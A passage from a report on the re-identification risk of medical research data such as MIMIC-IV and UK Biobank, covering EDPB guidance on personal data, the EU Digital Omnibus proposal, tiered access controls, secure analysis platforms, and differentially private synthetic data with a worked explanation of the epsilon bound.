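- Holders should be cautious about assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
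- If a recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify patients, the data can become personal for the recipient too.

The third point weakens Seastedt and colleagues' argument that criminals have easier targets. The EDPB does let holders weigh the value of the data against the cost and risk of identifying someone, but it expects AI agents to lower that cost.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute decides that nobody likely to obtain its table in a leak would know whether a particular patient is in it. This reasoning would be harder to apply to MIMIC-IV, because anyone who knows of a patient's intensive care stay can assume that the record is included.

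European lawmakers may still change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026, the National Law Review reports. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the member states would add text on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, and would exempt scientific research from some obligations. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position.

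### Proposals to change access

Behre and colleagues propose sorting medical data by their risk of re-identification, and a data holder could use the results to decide how strictly to control access. PhysioNet already has different levels of access. Its Bridge2AI-Voice project, for example, offers features computed from voice recordings through PhysioNet, but researchers who want the recordings themselves must apply to a committee and get their institution's approval. Washington State adopted a similar system after Sweeney's test.

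The weakness of this approach is that a grade can become outdated. If a new attack raises the re-identification risk of a data set that thousands of people have already downloaded, a stricter grade affects only new applicants. Reviews also take staff time, and a small team can quickly fall behind, as PhysioNet's delays show.

Another option is to require Expert Determination for all releases and abandon the Safe Harbor checklist. The strongest evidence for this option is the California pollution study, in which Sweeney and colleagues used housing details that the checklist does not cover. An expert could have looked for such details, as El Emam's team did with the insurance claims. But experts cost money, so a small hospital might decide not to share its data at all. HHS also sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same database.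 Some leading advocates of expert methods also have a commercial interest in them.

Shah would rely less on de-identification of either kind. He argues that the law should protect records used for research in the same way as records that a doctor sends to a physiotherapist, and that patients who benefit from other people's data have a duty to share their own. Research records would then keep their real dates and ages, but a theft would expose far more identifying information about patients than MIMIC-IV contains.

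Secure analysis environments address the problem of stolen copies more directly. Researchers work on the data holder's computers and take away only results, so the holder can see what they do and close an account without leaving them with a full copy of the data. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) argues that vetting researchers and institutions is not enough.

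UK Biobank already required researchers to use a restricted cloud platform when it discovered the listings. It then suspended access and introduced limits on exporting files, so how well such a platform protects records depends on what it lets researchers take out. AI makes exports harder to police, because a trained model is a legitimate result but may contain parts of the records. Restricted platforms also cost money to run, and other teams can check a published result only if the data holder gives them access.

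### Synthetic data with a formal guarantee

A holder could instead publish artificial records and keep the real ones. As the tests on MIMIC-IV showed, some generators reveal a lot about who was in their training data, so supporters of this approach want generators that satisfy differential privacy. The guarantee compares the real data set *D* with a version *D*′ from which one patient has been removed. For any set of possible outputs *S*, the generator *M* must satisfy

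P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

and the same must hold with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less any one patient can affect the result. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison for testing whether an inference comes from a particular person's record.

The formula limits what an attacker can learn about whether a patient was in the data. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) sure, which is 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1 and over 99% if it is 5. Unlike any protection from date shifting or age capping, this limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, including real admission dates, newspaper stories and earlier releases.

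A generator with a large ε can be called differentially private even though it guarantees almost no privacy. The guarantee also has to cover a patient's whole record. If it covers only one stay at a time, a patient with 20 stays gets much weaker protection.

Stronger privacy also makes the data less accurate, especially for rare diseases and very old patients, because the method limits each individual's influence. Shah warns that technical solutions taken too far could make data useless for research. A researcher who finds an unexpected pattern in synthetic records would still need to check it against the real ones, which the hospital would have to keep and protect.
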